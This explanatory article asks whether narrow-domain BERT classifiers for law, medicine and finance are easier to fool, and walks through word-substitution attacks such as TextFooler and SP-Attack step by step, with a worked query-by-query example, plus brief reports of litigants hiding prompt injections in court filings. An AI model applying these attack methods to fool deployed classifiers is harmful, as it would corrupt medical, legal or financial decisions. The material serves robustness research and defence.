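# Are narrow-domain text classifiers, such as legal and medical models, easier to fool?

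## What is a narrow-domain text classifier, and how is one attacked?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. A spam filter is one example. A narrow-domain classifier labels texts from one field, such as court cases, hospital notes or company news. With any kind of classifier, someone can change a few words, keep the meaning roughly the same, and get a different label. The altered text is called an adversarial example. Computer scientists first described such inputs formally in 2004, when they studied how spammers got past filters (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, 2019). Few studies have directly tested whether specialising a classifier makes it easier or harder to fool, and their results disagree.

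One legal task is to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, tested their models on cases from this court. In medicine, Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes to discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Hospitals use the codes for statistics and to get paid. A note can have up to 20 codes, and the notes from three hospitals in Taiwan contained 17,745 different ones. The labels are simpler in finance, where Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, built a model that marks sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral.

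### How a general model becomes a specialised one

Most of the specialised classifiers discussed here are derived from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, but the research on this question developed around it.

BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, the training program hides 15% of the words and word pieces in a large body of general text (Wikipedia and a collection of books) and adjusts the model's weights until it fills the gaps well. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and train the model on labelled examples of one task, such as case facts paired with the Court's finding. A general BERT fine-tuned on court cases is already a legal classifier in a weak sense.

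Specialisation in the stronger sense adds domain pre-training, in which the model learns to fill gaps in the field's own texts before any training on labelled examples. The shorter way to do this is to continue training from BERT's finished weights, keeping its tokenizer vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word pieces into which the model splits its input. The longer way is to start from random weights and build a new vocabulary from the field's texts, usually about as long as the old one. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for the overdose treatment naloxone, so BERT splits the word into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained a model called PubMedBERT from scratch on medical abstracts, and its vocabulary contains the whole word.

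Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, took the shorter route by continuing BERT's training on biomedical abstracts and full articles. They kept BERT's vocabulary partly so that the two models would stay interchangeable. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019), in *SCIBERT*, trained versions by both routes on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical. LEGAL-BERT also has versions by both routes, trained on 12 GB of English-language laws, judgments and contracts. Two unrelated models are called FinBERT. Araci's started from BERT and continued training on Reuters news. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020), in *FinBERT*, released four versions, two by each route, trained on company reports, earnings calls and analysts' reports. So a result for "FinBERT" or "Legal-BERT" that doesn't specify the version doesn't show which vocabulary the model had.

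Domain pre-training usually improves accuracy somewhat. On sentences from financial news, Yang and colleagues measured 87.2% for their best FinBERT and 83.5% for the better of two general BERTs. The gains can be slight in law, where Chalkidis and colleagues found an improvement of 0.8% on the yes-or-no version of the human rights task and 2.5% on a harder version with several labels per case. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, found that the gain on three legal tasks depended on how specialised the task was. These results all measure clean accuracy, the share of texts a classifier labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them.

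### A word-substitution attack, query by query

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. Submitting a text to see the output is called a query, and queries are the main resource the attacker uses.

The attack first submits the original text and records the probability of its label. It then deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and scores the word by how far that probability falls. If the deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. The attack ranks the words so that it tries to replace the highest-scoring ones first, then removes stop words such as "the" from the ranking.

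For the top-ranked word, the attack lists up to 50 near-synonyms using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for words with similar meanings. It removes any that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate similarity model. It then submits the sentence to the classifier once with each remaining word. If any of them change the label, the attack keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowered the probability of the original label, if any did, and moves on to the next word.

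In an invented example, a classifier marks clinical notes "urgent" or "routine", and an attacker submits the sentence "The patient reports severe abdominal pain since yesterday." The classifier returns "urgent" with probability 0.91. The attacker then sends eight more queries, each with a different word deleted, and ranks the words by how much each deletion changes that probability.

| Word deleted | Probability of "urgent" | Fall |
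|---|---|---|
| severe | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| pain | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| abdominal | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| yesterday | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| reports | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| patient | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| since | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The attack starts with "severe". Suppose the word vectors give "intense", "serious", "extreme", "severely" and "harsh" as replacements. The part-of-speech filter removes "severely" and the similarity filter removes "harsh". Neither step uses a query, since both filters run on the attacker's own computer. Queries 10 to 12 test the other three words, and the probability falls to 0.74 with "intense", 0.66 with "serious" and 0.79 with "extreme". The label has not changed, so the attack keeps "serious", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "pain". The filters leave "ache", "discomfort" and "soreness", and queries 13 to 15 return 0.52, 0.41 and 0.47. The last two words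 flip the label, and the attack uses "discomfort" because the similarity model scores it as closer to the original. The final text, "The patient reports serious abdominal discomfort since yesterday", is classified as "routine".

The attack took 15 queries, nine of them before it had changed anything. If each of the six content words had three candidate replacements, the search space, meaning all the altered texts that the rules allow, would contain up to 4,095 sentences, of which the attack tried six. A doctor might reasonably object that "serious discomfort" is milder than "severe pain". The similarity filter relies on a score from another model, not a clinician's judgment, so an adversarial example is meant to preserve the original meaning, but someone has to check whether it does.

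The ranking takes one query per word, so long documents require many queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Court judgments can be far longer, though attackers have ways to reduce the number of queries.

### Characters or words, and how much the attacker sees

TextFooler swaps whole words, while character-level attacks insert, delete or exchange letters, leaving typos that a reader can still understand. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested both kinds of attack on four biomedical models, including BioBERT and SciBERT, over five tasks. On average, the models' scores fell by 21 points under character-level changes and 18.9 under word-level ones. In one sentence, misspellings such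 as "recieved", "capsul" and "plaecbo" were enough to make BioBERT miss that the sentence described a treatment. Moradi and Samwald suggest that a misspelt word breaks into pieces that were rare in the model's training data. Their remedy, adversarial training, adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data.

One of their word-level examples shows how hard it is to judge whether a word swap preserves meaning in a specialist field. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and among other swaps the attack changed "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack, to "severe STEMI". BioBERT changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral", which Moradi and Samwald count as an error. But "acute" in medicine describes sudden onset, and a heart attack can be acute without being severe, so "neutral" may well be the right answer to the altered question.

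Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attack uses the model's weights or its gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. An attacker with gradients can estimate which words matter without deleting them one at a time. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. With soft-label access, the attacker sees the probabilities, as in the example above. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the chosen label. All eight entries in the deletion table would then be "urgent", so the attacker could not rank the words. TextFooler is therefore a black-box attack that needs soft labels, which some writers call grey-box. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, the white-box attacks generally did more damage than the black-box ones.

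### Measuring the damage

After-attack accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly once an attacker has altered them. Many studies report it, and it is a poor basis for comparing two models whose clean accuracies differ, as those of general and specialised models usually do. The attack success rate corrects for the difference. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, give the standard formula:

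attack success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

Suppose a specialised model labels 95 of 100 contracts correctly before an attack and 38 after it, while a general model goes from 70 to 35. The specialised model was easier to fool, because the attack overturned 57 of its 95 correct answers, a success rate of 60%, compared with 35 of the general model's 70, or 50%. Accuracy after the attack hides this difference, since the specialised model started far enough ahead to still finish slightly ahead, 38 to 35. Counting lost points can mislead in a similar way, because a 30-point drop is a third of the correct answers for a model that starts at 90 but half for one that starts at 60.

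A firm choosing software might still reasonably prefer the specialised model in this example, because it gets more contracts right both with and without an attack. But that doesn't show that the model is harder to fool. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attacker had the same candidate sets, similarity threshold and query limit in both cases.

### Who would do this

Medical billers, litigants and companies that issue financial news all have a motive to fool text classifiers, but few of them could run the attack above on the system they want to fool. Finlayson and colleagues describe how American providers already choose billing codes to suit insurers' automated checks. They sketch a hypothetical note in which replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "abuse" with "dependence" lowers a patient's opioid risk from high to low, though they knew of no sophisticated attack of this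 kind in health care at the time. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a plaintiff in the United States hid instructions to any AI in white 3-point type, and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes a similar attempt that ended in a fine of $16,000. Both cases are evidence of motive only, since hidden commands are not word substitutions. Companies that issue financial news come closest to word substitution. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that firms with many machine readers tone down wording that algorithms score as negative. They also report that machine downloads of American company filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. A biller learns only whether the insurer paid, which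 is at best a hard label that arrives slowly, and a litigant will usually see no output at all. An issuer can download a public FinBERT and query it as often as it likes, but an investment fund's private model may behave differently.

### Two opposed expectations

There is a decent argument that specialisation should make a classifier harder to fool. BERT splits the enzyme name "acetyltransferase" into seven fragments with no medical meaning, so it may represent the sentence poorly even before an attack. A model trained on millions of clinical notes has processed the same finding in many wordings, so one more synonym should matter less. Moradi and Samwald's results offer some support. They tested both BioBERT and Bio-ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT with further training on two million clinical notes. On a task built from clinical sentences, TextFooler succeeded 18% of the time against Bio-ClinicalBERT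 and 20% against BioBERT. On questions about research abstracts, it succeeded more often against Bio-ClinicalBERT (25% against 21%), as one would expect if familiarity with the text protects a model. But on a third task, also drawn from abstracts, Bio-ClinicalBERT was again harder to fool (13% against 19%). All four models in the experiment were specialised, so it doesn't show how a general model would compare.

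The opposite expectation, that specialised classifiers are easier to fool, is based on the texts they read. Chalkidis and colleagues remark that specialised writing may have more standardised syntax, a narrower range of topics and fewer senses per term. They offered this as a reason to think small models would be enough, but it could also be a reason to worry. A classifier can score well on such text by depending on a few fixed phrases, and an attacker who rewords those phrases has little else to overcome. Jin and colleagues saw something similar in general text, where a handful of keywords drove the prediction. Two other reasons often given are that specialised models have smaller vocabularies and that specialist words have fewer substitutes. Having fewer substitutes could help or hinder an attacker, who needs fewer queries but also has fewer chances to flip the label.

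## Do specialised classifiers have smaller vocabularies, and would that make them easier to fool?

Most specialised language models have a tokenizer vocabulary as large as BERT's, and a few have a larger one. The idea that a smaller vocabulary makes these models easier to fool is therefore based on a false premise if "vocabulary" means the tokenizer's list. The idea is more plausible under some other meanings of the word.

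For the invented classifier that marks clinical notes "urgent" or "routine", "vocabulary" could mean the tokenizer's list, all the distinct words in the doctors' notes, the words the classifier relies on, such as "severe" and "pain", or the substitutes available to an attacker, such as "intense" and "serious". These four can change independently. A hospital could double the length of the tokenizer's list without changing what its doctors write. TextFooler would still offer the same near-synonyms, because its word vectors don't depend on the classifier's tokenizer.

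### Tokenizers of the same length

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. BioBERT keeps them all, and so does ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital records, according to Chen and colleagues. Developers who train from scratch could choose any vocabulary size, but they tend to copy BERT's. Beltagy and colleagues gave SciBERT 30,000 entries to match BERT. Chalkidis and colleagues gave the from-scratch LEGAL-BERT a new vocabulary of the same size, and PubMedBERT's is also that size. The medical BERT in *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) has 30,500 entries, also to match BERT.

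Three legal models have larger vocabularies than BERT. BERTLaw, the model in *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022), has slightly more entries. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) kept BERT's vocabulary and added whole legal terms. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) gave its model for court decisions the largest vocabulary of the three, with 50,000 entries. The paper copied this size from RoBERTa, a later general model, but its attempt to pre-train its own model failed.

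The vocabularies differ much more in content than in length. Only 42% of SciBERT's entries are also in BERT's list. SciBERT and PubMedBERT overlap more. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (2024) reports a Jaccard index of 0.49 for them (the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either), which for two lists of equal length means they share about 66% of their entries. Even a field's own vocabulary does not cover all its common terms. According to *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020), BERT splits "appendicitis" into four pieces and SciBERT splits it into three.

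A vocabulary suited to the domain helps a model with unaltered text. Gu and colleagues found that PubMedBERT did significantly worse when they trained it with BERT's vocabulary instead of its own. But such a vocabulary could also make a model easier to fool. PubMedBERT has a single entry for "naloxone", so a typo would make it read the word as fragments, whereas BERT reads the word as fragments even when it is spelled correctly. This is a guess, and it concerns which words are in the vocabulary rather than how many.

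### Does a shorter list make a model fragile?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how easily attacks fool classifiers that are trained for the same field and differ only in vocabulary size. Comparing SciBERT, which has its own vocabulary, with BioBERT, which uses BERT's, would not isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in both the contents of their vocabularies and their training texts.

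The best evidence comes from general models. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. Their vocabularies range from 259 entries, for ByT5, which splits text into bytes, to more than 256,000. Native speakers of five languages then altered easy multiple-choice questions in ways that real users do, such as adding typos, omitting accents or inserting stray spaces. The researchers calculated each model's drop in accuracy with the same formula as an attack success rate.

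The models with smaller vocabularies were not consistently more fragile. The smallest vocabulary had 259 entries, and its model lost 22% on average, the same as XGLM, whose vocabulary is about a thousand times as large. Aya, which also has over 256,000 entries, lost 26%. The most robust model lost 17% and uses TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries, close to BERT's vocabulary size. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it is consistent. It has one entry for "hello" with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers have two.

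These results are evidence against a simple link between length and fragility, but they don't settle the question. The 14 tokenizers differ in several respects at once, so the other differences could be masking an effect of length. The alterations were also ones that people make naturally, and the ranking might change against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

A smaller vocabulary can even be a defence. *Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a system that maps each sentence to one of a smaller set of codes before it reaches the classifier, so that many misspellings of a sentence become the same input. Across six general language tasks, BERT with this system kept an average accuracy of 71.3% against every typo in the family considered. An earlier defence that corrects typos kept 35.3% against a simple attack. However, a set of codes that is too small would merge sentences that need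 different labels. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model trained on only one way of splitting each text becomes too sensitive to that split, whatever the size of its vocabulary.

### Do lawyers and doctors use fewer words?

The texts might still be less varied, even if the tokenizers' vocabularies are not smaller. German legal texts have a more limited vocabulary than German journalism, but American statutes look more ordinary. According to *A Century of Evolution* (2025), the number of distinct words in most of the United States Code grows roughly with the square root of the text's length, so four times as much text has about twice as many distinct words. Vocabulary grows at a similar rate in newspapers and web pages. The rate also varies considerably between areas of law, so a tax classifier and a family-law classifier may face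 quite different texts.

*Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* compares the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, of real clinical notes and Reddit posts. Two sets of clinical notes scored 0.078 and 0.063, and the Reddit posts scored 0.072. Synthetic notes written by a language model scored only 0.028. A classifier trained on synthetic notes might therefore learn from much more repetitive text than one trained on real notes.

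Small differences in this ratio don't mean much, though, because the ratio depends heavily on how much text one counts, as *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) stresses. Suppose a field has 1,000 distinct words in its first 10,000 words, a ratio of 0.10, and the number of distinct words grows with the square root of length. After a million words there are 10,000 distinct words and the ratio is 0.01, though the writing has not changed. A fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

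*Nominalization and Alternations in Biomedical Language* notes that specialised varieties of a language typically have fewer words but may use each in more grammatical roles, such as "increase" as both a noun and a verb. If a researcher counts each role separately, the specialised text can appear more diverse than ordinary English. The smaller vocabulary becomes visible only when the researcher plots how many new words appear as the sample grows, and the curve flattens. But scientific text also has a long tail of gene names and technical terms, which is why the survey of scientific language models describes its vocabulary as larger than that of other fields. Both descriptions could be right if a field repeats a small core of words and also has thousands of rare names.

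### How few words a classifier needs

A classifier may need only a small part of the vocabulary in its texts. In *How Large a Vocabulary Does Text Classification Need?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to learn which words they could do without, then removed as many as possible. On a set of news articles with 61,673 distinct words, 1,000 were enough to stay within 3% of the accuracy achieved with the full vocabulary. Accuracy depended heavily on which words were kept, ranging from 42.5% to 85.1% with random sets of 1,000.

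One of their networks sorted questions about air travel, a narrow subject, into 21 types using just 29 words. This fits the idea that narrow classifiers depend on a handful of terms. But the network that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and albums, needed only 427 of 563,355 words, fewer than the one for news. Chen, Su and colleagues attribute the differences to what each task requires. Recognising a traveller's request takes a few keywords, while judging whether one sentence follows from another took well over 1,000 words. There are legal and medical tasks similar to each of these.

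A classifier that could work with only 29 words may use more of them when it has the full vocabulary. Several words may then give it the same information, so an attacker who removes one leaves the others in place. Measuring how much a given word affects the classifier's output requires testing that word on the trained classifier.

### The flip capability of a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran that test on BERT in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They had noticed that existing attacks often succeed by changing one word. Of the adversarial examples that TextFooler found for film reviews, 49% differed from the original by a single word, and the share was about two-thirds for two other attacks, BAE and CLARE. The same words also recurred in successful attacks. For example, the classifier repeatedly relabelled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted.

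Their measure starts from the training sentences that the classifier labels correctly. They take a word *w* from the vocabulary and put it in place of each word of a sentence in turn. If any of the resulting sentences gets a wrong label, *w* can flip that sentence. The flip capability of *w*, written κ (kappa), is the share of sentences that it can flip:

κ(*w*) = sentences that *w* can flip ÷ all correctly labelled sentences

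The robustness of the whole classifier, written ρ (rho), is the share of sentence-and-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence. Xu and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two:

ρ = 1 − the mean of κ over the vocabulary

To see why, we can use a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each word, with a 1 where the word can flip the sentence's label and a 0 elsewhere. A word's κ is the average of its column. The average κ is therefore the share of 1s in the grid, and ρ is the share of 0s.

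Computing this exactly is slow. The measurements used about 1,000 sentences per task and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, excluding punctuation and word fragments. News items average 43 words, so replacing each word with every word in the vocabulary produces roughly 860 million altered sentences. On a single graphics processor, the news task took 197 hours and the film review task took 115.

They therefore designed a faster estimate, which uses the classifier's gradients. The algorithm hides one word of a sentence behind a blank and computes the gradient for the vector that represents the blank. From that one computation it can predict the effect of putting any of the 20,000 words there:

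predicted log-probability = log-probability with the blank + gradient · (vector of *w* − vector of the blank)

The dot stands for an inner product, which takes little compute. The algorithm sorts all the substitutions by this prediction and submits the most promising ones to the classifier, stopping after a fixed number of failures in a row (normally 512). A second pass tries words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label, each at its most promising position. The algorithm can miss flips but never reports false ones, so its estimate of κ is at or below the true value and its estimate of ρ is at or above it. The estimate of ρ was 91.5% on news, against an exact value of 90.9%, and 86.4% on film reviews, against 83.8%.

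### Is the power to flip labels concentrated in a few words?

Some words are much stronger than others, but weak words can flip labels too. In the exact measurements, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of news items and 12.4% of film reviews. For the top 0.1%, about 20 words, the figures were 38.7% and 49.4%. The 38.7% seems to be the minimum for that group, since "Linux" alone could flip 49% of news items. By the theorem, the average word flips 9.1% of news items and 16.2% of reviews, so the strongest words are several times as powerful as a typical one.

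*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), a news article from the university where the work was done, says that a tenth of 1% of the words could account for almost half of all the reversals in some applications. The measurements rule out such an extreme concentration for these two tasks. On news, the flips of all 20,000 words together equal those of 1,820 words that each flip every sentence. The strongest tenth of 1% is 20 words, which would account for only about 1% of the total even if each flipped every sentence. The "almost half" probably comes from the share of film reviews that a top word can flip.

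The strongest words differ by task. Seven of the top ten for news were about technology, while those for film reviews were mostly negative words such as "never". A sports report does not become a technology story because one of its words changes to "Linux", so that flip is a mistake. Changing a word to "never" can turn praise into criticism, so that flip may be correct. κ counts every change of label, even when the meaning of the sentence has changed too, so it probably overstates how easily the film classifier is fooled.

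When Xu and colleagues deleted the strong words for news from articles that contained them, accuracy hardly fell. The classifier can recognise a technology story without "Linux", yet the word's presence is often enough to produce that label. A list of the words a classifier needs, such as the 1,000 for news, could therefore miss the words an attacker would most like to add.

### Why ρ cannot compare two vocabularies

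If a legal classifier and a general one have different vocabularies, using ρ to judge which is more robust could be meaningless. For example, if a vocabulary has five words with κ of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.1 and ρ is 0.90. Removing the three words that can't flip anything raises the mean to 0.25 and lowers ρ to 0.75. The classifier then appears much weaker, although its strongest word still flips 40% of sentences and the attacker has the same two useful words as before.

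The same thing could happen with real vocabularies. Xu and colleagues counted 20,000 of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. If the other 10,000 couldn't flip any predictions, including them would raise ρ on news from 90.9% to 93.9% without any change to the classifier. A specialised vocabulary full of rare chemical names might therefore inflate a classifier's score, while a short vocabulary of common words might lower it unfairly. One remedy is to test both classifiers with the same list of words.

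ρ also varies widely when the vocabulary stays the same. For four classifiers built on one BERT, the estimates run from 72.6% for detecting hate speech to 91.5% for news. Whatever made the hate-speech classifier weaker, it was not a shorter tokenizer list.

### An attack with 50 words

Xu and colleagues used their measurements to build an attack called SP-Attack. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and substitutes each one at every position in a sentence, replacing one word at a time. A 32-word film review therefore gives 1,600 altered sentences. The attack tests these in random order until it has found 50 that change the label or has tested them all. From those that change the label, it picks the one with the best combination of fluency and similarity in meaning to the original, both scored by other language models.

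SP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews. TextFooler, which can change any number of words, managed 65.2% and 72.4%. CLARE did about as well as SP-Attack, with 84.4% and 90.0%. Human raters agreed that the texts altered by SP-Attack still deserved their original labels in 87% of cases for news and 93% for reviews. Those ratings cover only 100 examples per task on which all three attacks had succeeded, so they may be higher than they would be for a random sample. The raters were less sure that the meaning had survived, giving the altered news items an average of 3.47 out of 5 for similarity.

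The attack saves queries only once the list exists. On film reviews it used 470 queries per text, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, but building the list took 12,242 queries for every sentence used to estimate κ. With 1,000 such sentences, the attacker would have to attack about 12,400 reviews to save as many queries as the preparation used. Building the list also requires gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the words and leak them. An outsider might be able to prepare on a different model, since Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, used a group of models to build adversarial examples that fooled almost all the existing models they considered. This is perhaps the more realistic risk for a hospital or court system built on a public model.

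### Training against single-word changes

The defence, SP-Defense, is a form of adversarial training. At each step, half of the training texts have one word replaced by whichever word would do the most damage, as estimated from the gradients. The other half is a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with one random substitution, and texts containing a word that is much more common under a different label. The last kind covers words that are missing from the tokenizer's list but that an attacker can still use. The table shows BERT's results, in percent, before and after the defence.

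| Task | ρ | SP-Attack success | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.5 → 97.4 | 82.7 → 33.7 | 65.2 → 60.9 |
| Film reviews | 86.4 → 99.8 | 93.5 → 61.8 | 72.4 → 60.1 |
| Film review sentences | 74.7 → 90.0 | 82.1 → 68.8 | 63.6 → 62.8 |
| Hate speech | 72.6 → 96.6 | 92.1 → 64.4 | 57.2 → 55.8 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most slightly more than one point on any task. The defence protected substantially against SP-Attack, by 30.4 points on average, but only slightly against TextFooler, except on film reviews. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it did not help against SP-Attack on film reviews, where the attack's success rate was 73.2% before and 73.4% after. Xu and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, reporting the same average gains.

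The film-review row also shows that an attack can often succeed even when ρ is high. After the defence, ρ is 99.8%, but the attack still succeeds on 61.8% of reviews. One reason is that an attacker needs only one word that works. With 20,000 words to choose from, a ρ of 99.8% still leaves an average of 40 that can flip each sentence. The other reason is that the table gives ρ for sentences from the training data. On new reviews ρ was 83.1%, which leaves an average of more than 3,000 such words per sentence.

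### Which smaller vocabulary could matter

A specialised classifier could be easier to fool if its vocabulary is small in the sense that only a few words sway its output. If training on contracts or discharge notes leaves it with a few terms of very high κ, an attacker who learns them can try those first and ignore the rest. This could happen whatever the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The general classifiers in the single-word study also had such words, so any difference would be one of degree.

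Nobody appears to have measured κ for a legal, medical or financial classifier, so it is unclear whether specialised classifiers have fewer words that can flip a label, or stronger ones. A useful test would compare the strongest words of a specialised and a general classifier on the same task, using the same word list for both, and would count a flip only if an expert agreed that the correct label had stayed the same. The expert check could change the answer considerably, because a word that flips the classification of half of all discharge notes is of little use to an attacker who can't insert it without changing the diagnosis. Much therefore depends on which substitutes a specialist text allows.

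## How do specialist terms limit the changes an attacker can make?

Specialist terms have few exact synonyms, so an attacker who wants to keep a text's meaning has fewer words to try. This should make attacks on legal and medical classifiers shorter and more likely to fail. In practice, most attacks choose replacements from long, loose lists that contain few true synonyms. The measured success rate on specialist text can therefore be too low if the attacker lacked the field's terms, or too high if the original label is no longer correct for the altered text.

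### Where the substitutes come from

Every word-substitution attack has a rule for building a candidate set, the substitutes it may try for a given word. An attack called PWWS, for example, uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word.

TextFooler uses word vectors instead. Ordinary word vectors put "hot" close to "cold" because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler's vectors are adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. The attack considers the 50 nearest words and keeps only those whose similarity to the original is above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Jin and colleagues note that a longer list or a lower threshold would give the attack more words to try but preserve less of the meaning.

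A masked language model such as BERT can also supply candidate replacements, because it is trained to fill in missing words. The attack either hides a word or leaves it visible, then takes the model's top predictions for that position. These predictions usually fit the sentence, but they need not mean the same as the original word.

Medicine also has ontologies, databases that list the accepted names of each disease, drug or procedure. BBAEG, an attack designed for biomedical text, takes synonyms from these databases. Such synonyms come closest to what a doctor would call a synonym.

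Legal terms of art are hard to replace from any of these sources. "Estoppel" is a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement or promise that another person has relied on, and no other single English word means that. TextFooler can't replace "STEMI" with its exact equivalent, "ST-elevation myocardial infarction", because it only swaps one word for another. "Heart attack" is also more than one word, and it includes heart attacks that aren't STEMIs. Medicine has some exact one-word pairs, such as "fever" and "pyrexia" or "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen". Law probably has fewer, because lawyers tend to read a change of term as a change of meaning.

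A specialist term with few true synonyms can still have many candidate replacements. WordNet may list no synonyms for "estoppel", and word vectors give only the words that pass the similarity threshold, but a masked language model always returns the set number of candidates. In "The claim was barred by estoppel", it might replace "estoppel" with "limitation", which reads well but names a different defence. The attacker can also leave "estoppel" alone and change the ordinary words around it, such as "claim" and "barred".

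### A toy model of a small search space

A toy model with invented numbers shows what happens when candidates really are scarce. Suppose a text has 20 words that the attacker may change, one at a time, and each substitute has an independent 1% chance of flipping the label. The attacker tries substitutes until one works or none are left. If there are *n* substitutes in total, then:

success rate = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

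mean number of queries = success rate ÷ 0.01

The second formula holds because each query has a 1% chance of success, so the attacker averages one success per 100 queries, however many texts that takes.

| Candidates per word | Substitutes in total | Success rate | Mean queries, all texts | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | about 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 160 | 80% | 80 | 60 |
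| 2 | 40 | 33% | 33 | 19 |

Any given substitute is equally likely to fool the classifier in all three rows. With fewer candidates, the attack fails more often and uses fewer queries because the attacker runs out of substitutes to try, so a low query count is not evidence of a weak classifier. The last column is the most misleading. If each substitute had a 5% chance instead, an attacker with 50 candidates per word would succeed almost every time, after 20 queries on average. Seen alone, the averages for successful attacks, 19 and 20, would make the two cases look alike, although one attack works on a third of texts and the other on nearly all of them.

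In *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews was most robust in the test where the attack used the fewest queries. The attack used the same search procedure with three search spaces. With adjusted word vectors, it succeeded on 39.5% of reviews and used 810 queries on average. With WordNet, it succeeded on 63.2% and used 1,480. With HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, it succeeded on 93.2% and used 3,668. The search spaces also had different similarity filters, so their size may not fully explain the difference.

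The toy model leaves out that real attacks combine changes. This helps the attacker, because several weak changes may together flip a label that none would flip alone. Yoo and colleagues give the number of altered texts as (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1, for *W* words with *T* substitutes each. With only two substitutes for each of 20 words, that is about 3.5 billion texts, too many for any attack to try them all. A shortage of synonyms should therefore protect a short text, such as a single contract clause, better than a long judgment with hundreds of replaceable words.

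### Giving the attacker the field's own words

If specialist classifiers seem robust because the attacker's word list is too general, a better list should make them easier to fool. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Textual Adversarial Attack Scheme for Domain-Specific Models* that attacks using substitutes from general text were much weaker against domain-specific models than against general ones. They then trained word vectors on text from the target's own field and added the neighbouring words these gave to the general candidates, which significantly improved the attack.

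The abstract by Dong and colleagues gives no success rates, query counts or model names, so readers can't use it to check the size of either effect. It also leaves unclear whether anyone judged the meaning of the altered texts. One of the datasets, which they link to in a note, seems to consist of tweets about four South African banks, and such tweets differ greatly from court judgments.

They also switched to beam search when they added the words. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. The Yelp experiment suggests that this matters less than the words do. With the adjusted vectors, keeping eight texts instead of one raised the success rate from 39.5% to 42.7% and took nearly seven times as many queries, whereas changing the source of candidates more than doubled the success rate. If the same is true of specialist text, most of the improvement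 came from the field's own words. The domain-specific models would then have seemed robust largely because the attacker's dictionary lacked those words, which anyone with enough text from the field could add.

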